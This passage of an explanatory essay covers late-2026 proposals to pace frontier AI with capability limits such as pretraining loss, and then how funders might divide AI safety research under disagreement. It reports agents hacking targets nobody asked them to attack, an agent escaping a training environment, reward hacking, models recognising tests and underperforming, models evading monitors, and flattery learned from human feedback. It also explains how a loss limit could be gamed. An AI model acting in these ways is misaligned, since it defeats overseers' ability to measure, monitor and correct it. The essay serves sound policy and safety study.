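*Pacing* means limiting the speed or level of AI development so that safeguards can keep up. The signatories asked only for the ability to do this, so people could sign whether they wanted a slowdown immediately or hoped never to need one. They could also disagree about whether to limit yearly progress or set a level of ability that no company may pass.

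*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that the slowdown should begin. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors (*recursive self-improvement*), and this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Amodei was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had hacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet. A pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, but Amodei thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

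Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

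By October some people were discussing a cap on AI's intelligence. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported that several speakers at a Berkeley conference had raised the idea days after company executives signed the White House Accord. The speakers gave few details, and Newton noted that nobody yet had the means to enforce one.

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published years of OpenAI's internal measurements and proposed that companies use them to set common limits. No company would pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, links the timing to two pieces of news that had frightened many researchers. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, and a mathematician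 had proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased Anthropic model.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed limits on AI capabilities in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would apply to how capable AI becomes relative to people and could loosen as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each limit. Altman said that he and Brockman both think handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but disagree about the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

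Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own measurements in return, and argued that Pachocki's measure has three drawbacks as a basis for limits.

### What perplexity measures

The measure is *pretraining loss*, which shows how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. To calculate it, researchers take text that the model has never seen and divide it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and researchers note the probability it gives to "chocolate". They do this for every token in the text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. If the text has *N* tokens and the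 model gives the correct ones probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and *perplexity* is e^loss. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures loss on some of its own computer code that it keeps out of training. By Pachocki's figures, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 47%.

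This seemingly small improvement can accompany such a large change in ability because, according to Pachocki, predicting text and compressing it are mathematically equivalent. A program can store text in less space by giving short codes to the tokens a model expects, and the average number of bits per token is the loss divided by ln 2. A loss of 0.99 needs about 1.43 bits per token and a loss of 0.76 needs 1.10, so the better model could shrink the same code by a further 23%. To do so, it must find regularities that the weaker model missed, and these are often the hard ones, such as what a long program will do. Pachocki thinks most other techniques in modern AI mainly use the intelligence that comes from learning to compress.

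### The case for perplexity

Sets of exam questions stop being useful once models answer nearly all of them correctly. Loss can keep falling for much longer, although it never reaches zero because no one can predict text perfectly. It also reflects a wide range of knowledge rather than a single skill, and a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

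Many existing rules rely on computing power. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Companies have learned to train better models with the same computing power, and loss reflects that improvement. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, called perplexity, which is calculated from loss, "a natural metric to track" and to set limits on.

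Pretraining loss may also have given an early warning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Some of this acceleration might come from the way OpenAI measures loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledged it had little held-out text. Ord also pointed out that recent models train on more code, so they might improve more at predicting code than at everything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested openly published models on code, web pages and other text and found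 that scores on the three were strongly correlated, which somewhat eases this concern.

Yudkowsky raised a harder problem when he said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Researchers can predict fairly well how far loss will fall, but not what a model will be able to do at a given loss. A limit of 0.70 might be far too strict, or models might gain the ability that people most wanted to prevent before they reach it.

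### What reinforcement learning adds

Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The examples combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, which reduces results from many tests to one number:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
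| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

OpenAI's own chart supports the objection. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. Anyone judging OpenAI's progress over that period by loss alone would have concluded that very little was happening.

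Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on loss would not prevent. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov predicted each model's score on a public capability index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

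If this also holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could roughly halve the speed of progress. Suppose people need two more years to learn to monitor the next generation of models. In that time, scores would rise by about 27 points without a limit and about 14 points with one, so the limit would gain people roughly a year. That is worth having, but AI's abilities would still grow considerably before monitoring improved. The gain could also be smaller, because Ivanov's figures come from a period when companies could work on both kinds of training. Under a limit on one, they would put more effort into the other.

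Kaplan acknowledges that Pachocki suggested setting limits by loss and other measurements. The objection is therefore strong against a limit based on loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose, but much weaker against using loss as one of several measures.

### How to look weaker than you are

Companies normally want good scores, so test designers worry about models that look better than they are. A limit on loss would instead give companies a reason to make their models look worse. Kaplan warns that they could do so with almost no downside, for example by changing how they train a model or the test format.

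Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, yet it could be brilliant at everything else.

A company could also raise the measured loss without giving up a letter. It could add a meaningless token to the model's vocabulary, give that token a probability of one half at every step, and halve all the other probabilities. Halving them adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss, so a model with a true loss of 0.76 would have a measured loss of 1.45, much worse than GPT-3.5's. When customers used the model, the company could restore the original exactly with a line of code that ignores the token and doubles the other probabilities.

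An outside evaluator with access to the model would catch this trick easily. Choices about training data would be harder to police, because a company might have a good reason to leave out text that resembles the test. OpenAI has tracked loss since at least 2019 and found it useful, but during that time its researchers wanted loss to be low and had nothing to gain by raising it.

### Which kind of training is riskier?

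Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous by pushing companies towards reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat when the grader doesn't detect the cheating. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, each with its own tasks and grader, and Kaplan reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Companies waiting at a limit could also use the time to find better training methods, then advance suddenly when the limit loosened.

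More pretraining has its own dangers. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. A limit on loss might therefore help preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the main ways people supervise AI and one that Pachocki wants to protect.

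Neither argument shows which route is riskier for a given level of ability. Researchers could compare two groups of models with the same capability scores, one that gained more of its ability from pretraining and one that gained more from reinforcement learning. They could measure how often each group cheated or exceeded its instructions, and how often monitors noticed. If the models with more reinforcement learning behaved no worse and were easier to monitor, Kaplan's third objection would be much weaker. If they misbehaved much more, limiting only pretraining would be a mistake.

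### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but they are harder to measure. Capability tests become less useful over time, and a model that recognises a test can deliberately do badly. A model that is good at evading monitors might also hide that ability.

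Kaplan would combine the measures with a waiting period proposed by Amodei. For some time after finishing training a new model, a company would not develop stronger AI using internal models that could advance the frontier. This would give people time to study each new model before it helped to build the next one, and wouldn't require anyone to say how intelligent a model is. However, someone would have to decide what counts as developing stronger AI. An engineer who asks a model to fix a slow database may be speeding up the next training run without thinking of the work as AI research.

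### Two curves that nobody can compare

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses from the first Claude model to its latest internal ones, but nobody can put them on the same scale as OpenAI's. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company tests its models on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

The choice of text matters because some code is more predictable, so a company with repetitive code will report a lower loss for an equally good model. The units differ because companies divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models need the same number of bits to store a file, but one company's system divides it into a quarter fewer tokens. Spreading the same total over fewer tokens raises that company's average by a third, so it would report a loss of 1.01 where the other reports 0.76. The slopes of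 their curves would also differ by a third. OpenAI has changed its method of dividing text since GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that its chart may not correct for this.

Researchers can remove the second problem by measuring loss per character instead of per token, and Ivanov made a similar correction. Solving the first requires a shared test. An outside body could write or collect new text, keep it secret, and run every company's models on it. It would need fresh text regularly, because anything it published could end up in the next model's training data. Mowshowitz thinks it is acceptable at first if figures can't be compared between companies, since each company's own trend is the most useful information. Such figures are enough for tracking progress, but companies can't share a limit of 0.70 if the number means something different for each of them.

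### Who would set and enforce the limit

The two companies differ less about measurement than the exchange between their scientists suggests. They differ more clearly over who should check the figures and whether companies can do this by agreement:

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What should people measure? | Pretraining loss, with other measurements | Loss, ability after training, evasion of monitoring, and the speed-up of AI research |
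| When should a company hold back? | When it reaches a limit and people cannot yet monitor the next level well enough | For a time after each new model, and whenever a shared measure requires it |
| Who verifies this? | Altman and Brockman's post names nobody, though OpenAI has said it will admit embedded evaluators | Embedded outside evaluators |
| Does it need a law? | Companies should agree on limits; Altman has also asked countries to adopt shared standards | Yes, with voluntary steps until there is one |

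OpenAI has not named a first limit. According to Constantin, the post by Altman and Brockman makes the limit depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. OpenAI has proposed something to measure but has not yet said what result should trigger a slowdown. Defining how good monitoring has to be is at least as hard as defining how capable a model is.

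In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a five-part law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. A company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm.

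Even if every company were willing to slow down, they might need government involvement, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei expects some kinds of coordination to need government support for legal reasons. A voluntary agreement also depends on every important company joining it. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. A company that expects to fall behind because its competitors keep going has less reason to pause next time.

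### Trying to measure the speed of AI research

Amodei and Kaplan worry most about AI speeding up its own development, which is hard to observe even from inside a company. In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

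Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the figure that attracted the most attention was the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude, about 26%. "Leads" means that the model does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. The share had been below 1% in February. To calculate it, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July records. Claude studied how the work was done, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated it. Claude was therefore judging its own contribution, although Anthropic's staff could check its ratings.

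AI's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one step after another, research would take 74% as long, or go 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger because AI also helps with most of the remaining tasks, or smaller if people spend much of the saved time checking results. Similarly, a rise from 1% to 26% doesn't show that Claude became 26 times as useful, since a modest improvement could move many tasks from "AI collaborates" to "AI leads" at once.

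The figures for oversight are also hard to interpret. In August, Anthropic's monitoring system blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by agents. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely tried anything dangerous or that the system missed most of their dangerous attempts. Another system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for closer examination, and people review about 50 of them.

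METR tried to measure the gain in speed directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

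Much of this estimate comes from the capability index that Kaplan later used. METR found that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

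By contrast, loss at OpenAI had been falling seven times as fast as before. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different quantities at different companies. But a rule to slow down when progress reached three times its old rate would have applied to OpenAI, based on loss, and not to Anthropic, based on the other measure. Nobody knows what would happen if both companies used the same measure.

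This uncertainty matters for Anthropic's own threshold because estimates of its research speedup fall close to it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

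When an estimate is this uncertain, a rule has to specify whether a company must stop if it might have passed the limit. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the limit of two, so Anthropic could continue if the rule required a company to stop only once it had clearly passed two, but would have to stop if the rule required a company to stay clearly below two. Two people could therefore agree on the measure, the limit and the data, and still disagree about whether the company had reached the limit.

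### Technical differences and commercial interests

Much of the dispute about loss is technical. Pachocki and Kaplan accept each other's data, and both think companies should track loss. They disagree mainly about how companies would respond to a limit and which kind of training is riskier, and experiments could improve their forecasts on both questions.

People with no commercial stake also support parts of each position. Several days before Kaplan, Mowshowitz pointed out that perplexity covers only pretraining, and Ivanov's measurements support the same objection. Anthropic's interests therefore don't explain the objection. Cotra supports basing limits on perplexity, so that proposal probably doesn't merely serve OpenAI either. Both companies also published figures that could help their competitors.

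Interests probably matter more to the timing of a slowdown and to what outsiders are allowed to see. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing. He argued that the industry should not be trusted to regulate itself. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader, and Amodei wrote that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But the leader may also have the most income to lose by delaying its next model, so Anthropic's position alone doesn't show whether pacing would help or hurt it.

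The evidence is stronger on verification. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of its assessment. Kahn reports that METR was not allowed to assess how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving models and making them safer, although the company had published its own figures for one week in July. Anthropic said that the redactions protected information that could help other developers advance faster. This may well be true, and secrecy could help control the pace of frontier development. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more because they can't see what the company removed. OpenAI proposed limits on a quantity that it measures on its own secret code.

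Because the companies measure loss on different scales, nobody outside them knows which would reach a common limit first. This makes it possible to test their motives. The companies could commit to a limit before an outside body measured all their models on the same secret text. If a company then withdrew its support after learning that its own model was closest to the limit, it would have shown that its interests influenced its position.

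## How should research effort be divided while the disagreement lasts?

Funders have to decide what to pay for before researchers settle their disputes. They could pay for experiments that might settle the disputes, back several methods at once, or favour work that people with different views all want. They could also ask experts to rate every area, then fund the areas with the highest scores. All four approaches become difficult when one group of researchers thinks another group's safety work does harm.

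### Paying to settle the question

Ines and Omar, the two invented researchers, disagree about whether dangerous errors show up early. If they do, programme A lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 points and programme B lowers it by 2. If they don't, A lowers it by 1 and B by 6. Suppose an experiment could settle the question before they start. Its *value of information* is how much they expect knowing the answer to improve their decision.

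Ines puts the chance of early errors at 80%. Without the experiment, she chooses A and expects 8.2 points. With it, she would choose A if errors show up early and B if they don't, so she expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6, or 9.2 points, which makes the experiment worth 1.0 point to her. Omar puts the chance at 30%. Without the experiment, he chooses B and expects 4.8 points. With it, he expects 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6, or 7.2 points, so the experiment is worth 2.4 points to him. Both should fund it. If the experiment used up part of their budget and the benefits shrank in proportion, Ines should be willing to spend up to about 11% of the budget on it, and Omar up to a third.

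The experiment would be most valuable, at about 3.1 points, to someone at the break-even probability of 38%. Its value falls to zero as a person becomes certain, so the most confident people have the least reason to support it, even if they are wrong.

Few real experiments give a certain answer. Suppose this one gives the right result 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. It is still worth 1.2 points to Omar, but nothing to Ines. A result against her view would lower her probability from 80% to 50%, which is still above the break-even point, so she would choose A anyway. The experiment would have to be right about 87% of the time to change her choice. If a funder asked them whether to run it, Ines would say it was pointless and Omar would say it was well worth the money, and both would be right by their own figures.

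Rosenberg and colleagues found that even their most promising question would narrow the gap between sceptics and concerned forecasters by only about 5%. But an experiment can be useful without bringing people closer to agreement. If the unreliable test came out against early errors, Ines would be at 50% and Omar at about 10%, almost as far apart as before. The test is still useful to Omar because the opposite result would lead him to switch programmes.

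Some questions are much easier to test than others. Researchers could plant hidden aims in a hundred models now and see whether interpretability tools help people find them. Nobody can yet test whether a model trained to accept shutdown will still accept it when it is far more capable than its trainers. Funders have to act on questions like that without knowing the answer.

### Backing several methods

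One response is to fund both programmes. In Ines and Omar's case, that would not help by itself if half the effort produced half the result. Ines would expect 5.5 points from an even split, compared with 8.2 from A alone. Splitting the effort raises the expected result only if the first people to work on a method achieve more than those who join later.

This is common in science, and the philosopher Kitcher (1990) showed what follows from it in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays give a chemist a better chance. Each chemist therefore sensibly uses X-rays, but the problem remains unsolved because only guesswork would have solved it. The group needed some chemists to build models, even though using X-rays was the reasonable choice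 for each of them.

In one version of his model, a method with *n* people working on it succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the highest chance it could reach with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. If *N* people are available and only one of two methods can succeed, the best number to put on the more promising method is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

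Suppose there are ten researchers, method A has at most a 55% chance of success, method B has at most 38%, and *k* is 0.25. If all ten work on A, it has a 50% chance of success. If seven work on A and three on B, A has a 45% chance and B has 20%. The formula gives the best split as 5.7 people on A, so putting six on A and four on B would be slightly better still. The group should put everyone on A only if A's highest chance were at least 12 times B's.

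Kitcher assumed that the two methods never both succeed, which he acknowledged was a simplification. How much the group gains by dividing depends heavily on that assumption:

| How the methods are related | All ten on A | Seven on A, three on B |
|---|---|---|
| Only one of them can work | 50% | 65% |
| Either is enough, and they succeed independently | 50% | 56% |
| Either is enough, but B works only if A does | 50% | 45% |
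| Safety needs both | 0% | 9% |

In the independent case, the chance that both methods fail is 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44, which leaves a 56% chance that at least one works. The exact split matters little here, since anything from five and five to eight and two gives 55% or 56%. Funding several projects does not guarantee a varied portfolio, as the third row shows. For example, two ways of detecting deception may both depend on the model's internal computations having parts that people can recognise. If the computations have no such parts, both methods fail.

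The last row applies to disputes in which the supposed rivals are parts of one solution. For example, a proof about an AI system might need a specification that researchers could write only after they understood what the system computes. If safety requires both, putting everyone on A has no chance of success. The best split is five and five, but it succeeds only 11% of the time, which might also be a reason to hire more people or allow more time.

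### Competition and communication among scientists

Most researchers choose their own methods. Kitcher showed that ambition can partly replace a planner in dividing them. Suppose that whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has the same chance of winning it. With eight people on A and two on B, each person on A has about a 5.9% chance of winning, but would have 6.7% after switching to B, so somebody moves. With seven on A and three on B, nobody gains by moving, and the group has reached a good division without planning it.

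This can fail when a method needs several people before it makes any progress, because the first person to switch to it gains nothing. Kitcher suggested that the head of a laboratory could solve this by moving a whole team at once. A funder can do the same by paying for five posts in a neglected area instead of one.

Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that science gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first because this divides researchers efficiently among projects. This priority rule works especially well when a second success adds little, as with finding a molecule's structure. It fits AI safety poorly, because a second safeguard may catch what the first one misses. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that the rule also discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments. This could be serious if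 a company released a model because a new test had found no deception and nobody had checked the test. Funders who want such checks will probably have to pay for them separately.

These models assume that everyone knows what everyone else is doing and how promising each method is. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010) describes simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman that drop this assumption. Zollman's scientists run experiments with noisy results to find out which of two hypotheses is true, and update their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts. Groups where each scientist heard from only two others reached the truth more often than groups where everybody heard from everybody. When the fully connected groups did reach the truth, they were about five times faster.

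Sharing all results can do harm because scientists learn mostly about the option they are working on. If a few early results are misleading and everyone sees them, everyone drops the better option, and nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. On the usual account, this happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in their stomachs, partly because it used a stain that shows those bacteria poorly. For more than 20 years afterward, most researchers did not pursue the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, who revived it, won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

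Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in 2025 and moved to simpler tools. That may well have been the right choice for the team, but if every other team had done the same, nobody would find out whether a better version of sparse autoencoders works.

Stubborn scientists can also keep studying an unpopular option long enough to test it fairly. But in Zollman's simulations, groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected kept disagreeing and failed to settle on the better option. AI safety may be more at risk of this than ulcer research was. Its camps seldom write papers together, and eight weeks of organised argument barely changed the views of the forecasters whom Rosenberg and colleagues studied. Finding the right answer slowly is also less attractive if companies will build much more capable systems within a year or two. Funders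 could reduce the risks of dropping a good method too early and of disagreeing indefinitely by supporting a minority method for a fixed period and agreeing beforehand which results would end the support.

### Work that several camps want

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021 that people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about its long-term dangers should cooperate on particular policies without first settling their differences. They took the idea from Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements. This kind of cooperation suits urgent practical problems when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. For example, both groups might want researchers to think about misuse before they publish a new method. People focused on present harms might worry that criminals could use it against vulnerable people, while those focused on long-term dangers might worry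 that it could help someone build a dangerous system later. The two groups might also cooperate on limits on military AI and protection against AI-generated disinformation.

Stix and Maas acknowledged that such agreements can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out their limits, and that they can cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. They thought the worst outcome would be agreement on something like "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", because the two sides would have stopped arguing about principles without getting a policy. A certification scheme that specifies the tests a product must pass would be concrete enough to avoid this.

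A measure that everybody can accept may not be everyone's first choice. Suppose a programme C would reduce the risk by 5 points whether or not errors show up early. Omar would slightly prefer it to B, which he expects to reduce the risk by 4.8 points. Ines expects C to reduce the risk by 3.2 points less than A would, so she should agree to C only if she and Omar have to act together and he would otherwise insist on B. If they have separate budgets, she should spend hers on A.

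*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) was an attempt to find common ground in technical research. It came out of an April conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A planning committee drafted a list of research problems and revised it over several rounds of comments. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, researchers from Chinese universities, and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose colleagues think that nearly all current methods will fail. They did not represent their employers.

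The document sorts the research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. To avoid arguments over words, it defines its terms without claiming that its definitions are better than others. It also identifies "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing what they learn. Boeing and Airbus, for example, share safety information because an accident to either company's aircraft makes people afraid of flying. Possible equivalents in AI include methods for assessing risks and for checking that a system meets its specification.

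Later events suggest that another of its examples, carefully defined risk thresholds, was too hopeful. OpenAI and Anthropic both want thresholds, but in late 2026 their leading scientists disagreed about what to measure, partly because of how companies would behave under a limit. Competitors can share a method of measuring risk more easily than a rule that might stop one of them before the other.

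*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also calls for tests that still work when a model recognises them, and for ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems. These additions respond to events rather than to one camp's theory, and people with very different forecasts could support them.

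Both editions are more useful for identifying problems researchers should not neglect than for deciding how much effort each problem deserves. They include both mathematical verification and interpretability, so a supporter of either can endorse the whole list, but a funder with $10 million still has to decide how much to give each.

### Averaging the experts

O'Brien and colleagues set out to provide the ranking that such lists lack. They used their survey ratings to give each area a "promise" score:

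promise = mean importance × mean tractability.

Predicting which new abilities will appear as models grow ranked first, scoring 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25) out of a possible 25. Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons ranked second, and tests for deception and scheming ranked third.

The formula first averages the raters' scores, which removes the disagreement between them. The twelve tractability scores for verifiable architectures, which included five 5s and three 1s, have a mean of 3.33. Eight 3s and four 4s would have the same mean and so contribute the same amount to the promise score, but they would mean that everyone thought $10 million might help a little. In fact, five experts were enthusiastic and three thought the money would achieve nothing. That split calls for a different decision, such as paying for a small trial that would show which group is right.

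Multiplying the two means also hides whether the raters who consider an area important are the same ones who consider it tractable. Suppose one rater gives an area 5 for both importance and tractability, and another gives it 1 for both. The means are 3 and 3, so the score is 9. The score is also 9 if one rater calls the area vital but hopeless (5 and 1) and the other calls it easy but useless (1 and 5). In the first case one rater thinks the area is an excellent investment, but in the second nobody does, because each rater's own product is only 5.

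O'Brien and colleagues report the variances separately and describe their results as directional, so readers can recover some of what the ranking leaves out. They also disclose that three people rated the importance of the top area and four rated its tractability. If one of the three had answered 3 instead of 5, the area would have fallen to sixth place.

The ranking also depends on defining tractability by what $10 million could achieve in two years. Access control and interface hardening, which protects models from unauthorised users, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. A government with a billion dollars and ten years might rank it near the top. O'Brien and colleagues list important but less tractable areas separately and recommend larger, longer programmes for them.

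A third difficulty is that the scale has no way to mark an area as harmful. Someone who thinks that research in an area would do nothing for safety can strongly disagree that it would reduce severe harm, and give it a 1. Someone who thinks it would make a catastrophe more likely can only give it a 1 as well, so the lowest promise score the formula can produce is 1. One respondent worried that research on predicting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would help developers create them and that this could offset the gain in safety, but the comment did not affect the area's score.

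### When one camp's safety work is another's danger

Spreading money across methods protects a funder if some turn out to be useless, but the main objection is that it can make matters worse if some are harmful. The longest argument over whether a method is harmful is about *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, now a standard way to turn a language model into a useful assistant.

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated the method in 2017 by teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched about 900 pairs of short clips and chose the better one in each, so nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip. A second network learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices. If two clips have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the network predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)), so a lead of one point means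 a 73% chance. Reinforcement learning then trained the robot to earn high scores.

Christiano saw training AI systems on human feedback as safety research, because people can't write down everything they want from a system but can often recognise it. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Supporters could see the result as progress in making models do what people ask, while to critics it meant that safety researchers had given AI companies a much better product.

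In January 2023 Christiano defended research on training models with people's judgments against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. He argued that this was the simplest plausible approach to alignment, so researchers needed to try it to study where it breaks down. He thought it had added little to companies' revenue so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway. He also argued that holding it back might have led people to underestimate AI for longer, followed by more sudden progress once they noticed. He did not think that every improvement to the method was progress in alignment.

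Readers replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT only two months earlier. It had attracted enormous attention and investment, and they thought feedback training was a large part of what set it apart from older models. Other critics objected that a model trained on people's approval learns to produce what they approve of, which may include flattery and convincing mistakes. The training could then make a model look safe while making its faults harder to see.

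The critics were right that the method made models more useful, as the 2022 comparison shows. Christiano's claim that others would soon have found it is also plausible, since companies had an obvious commercial reason to look. The harm depends on how many months the research sped up progress by, which nobody can measure. The complaint about flattery is easier to test, and developers have since had to correct models that flattered their users.

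Such a dispute changes the calculation for Ines and Omar. Suppose Omar comes to believe that programme A makes AI more profitable, so that if errors stay hidden it adds 5 points to the risk instead of taking off 1. By his probabilities, A's expected reduction in risk is now 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5, or −0.5 points, so he would rather Ines did nothing. Ines might accept the 5-point figure and still expect a reduction of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5, or 7 points, so she would carry on. A funder who gave them equal grants would be paying for work that Omar thinks increases the risk.

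They could still look for a version of A that both accept. Ines might share her results only with the teams that test models, or leave out the parts that mainly make a product better. The drawback is that other researchers could not check or build on what they hadn't seen. Funders can help by asking each applicant's strongest critics whether they consider the work unpromising or harmful, since a low score could mean either.

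### Good practice or missing science

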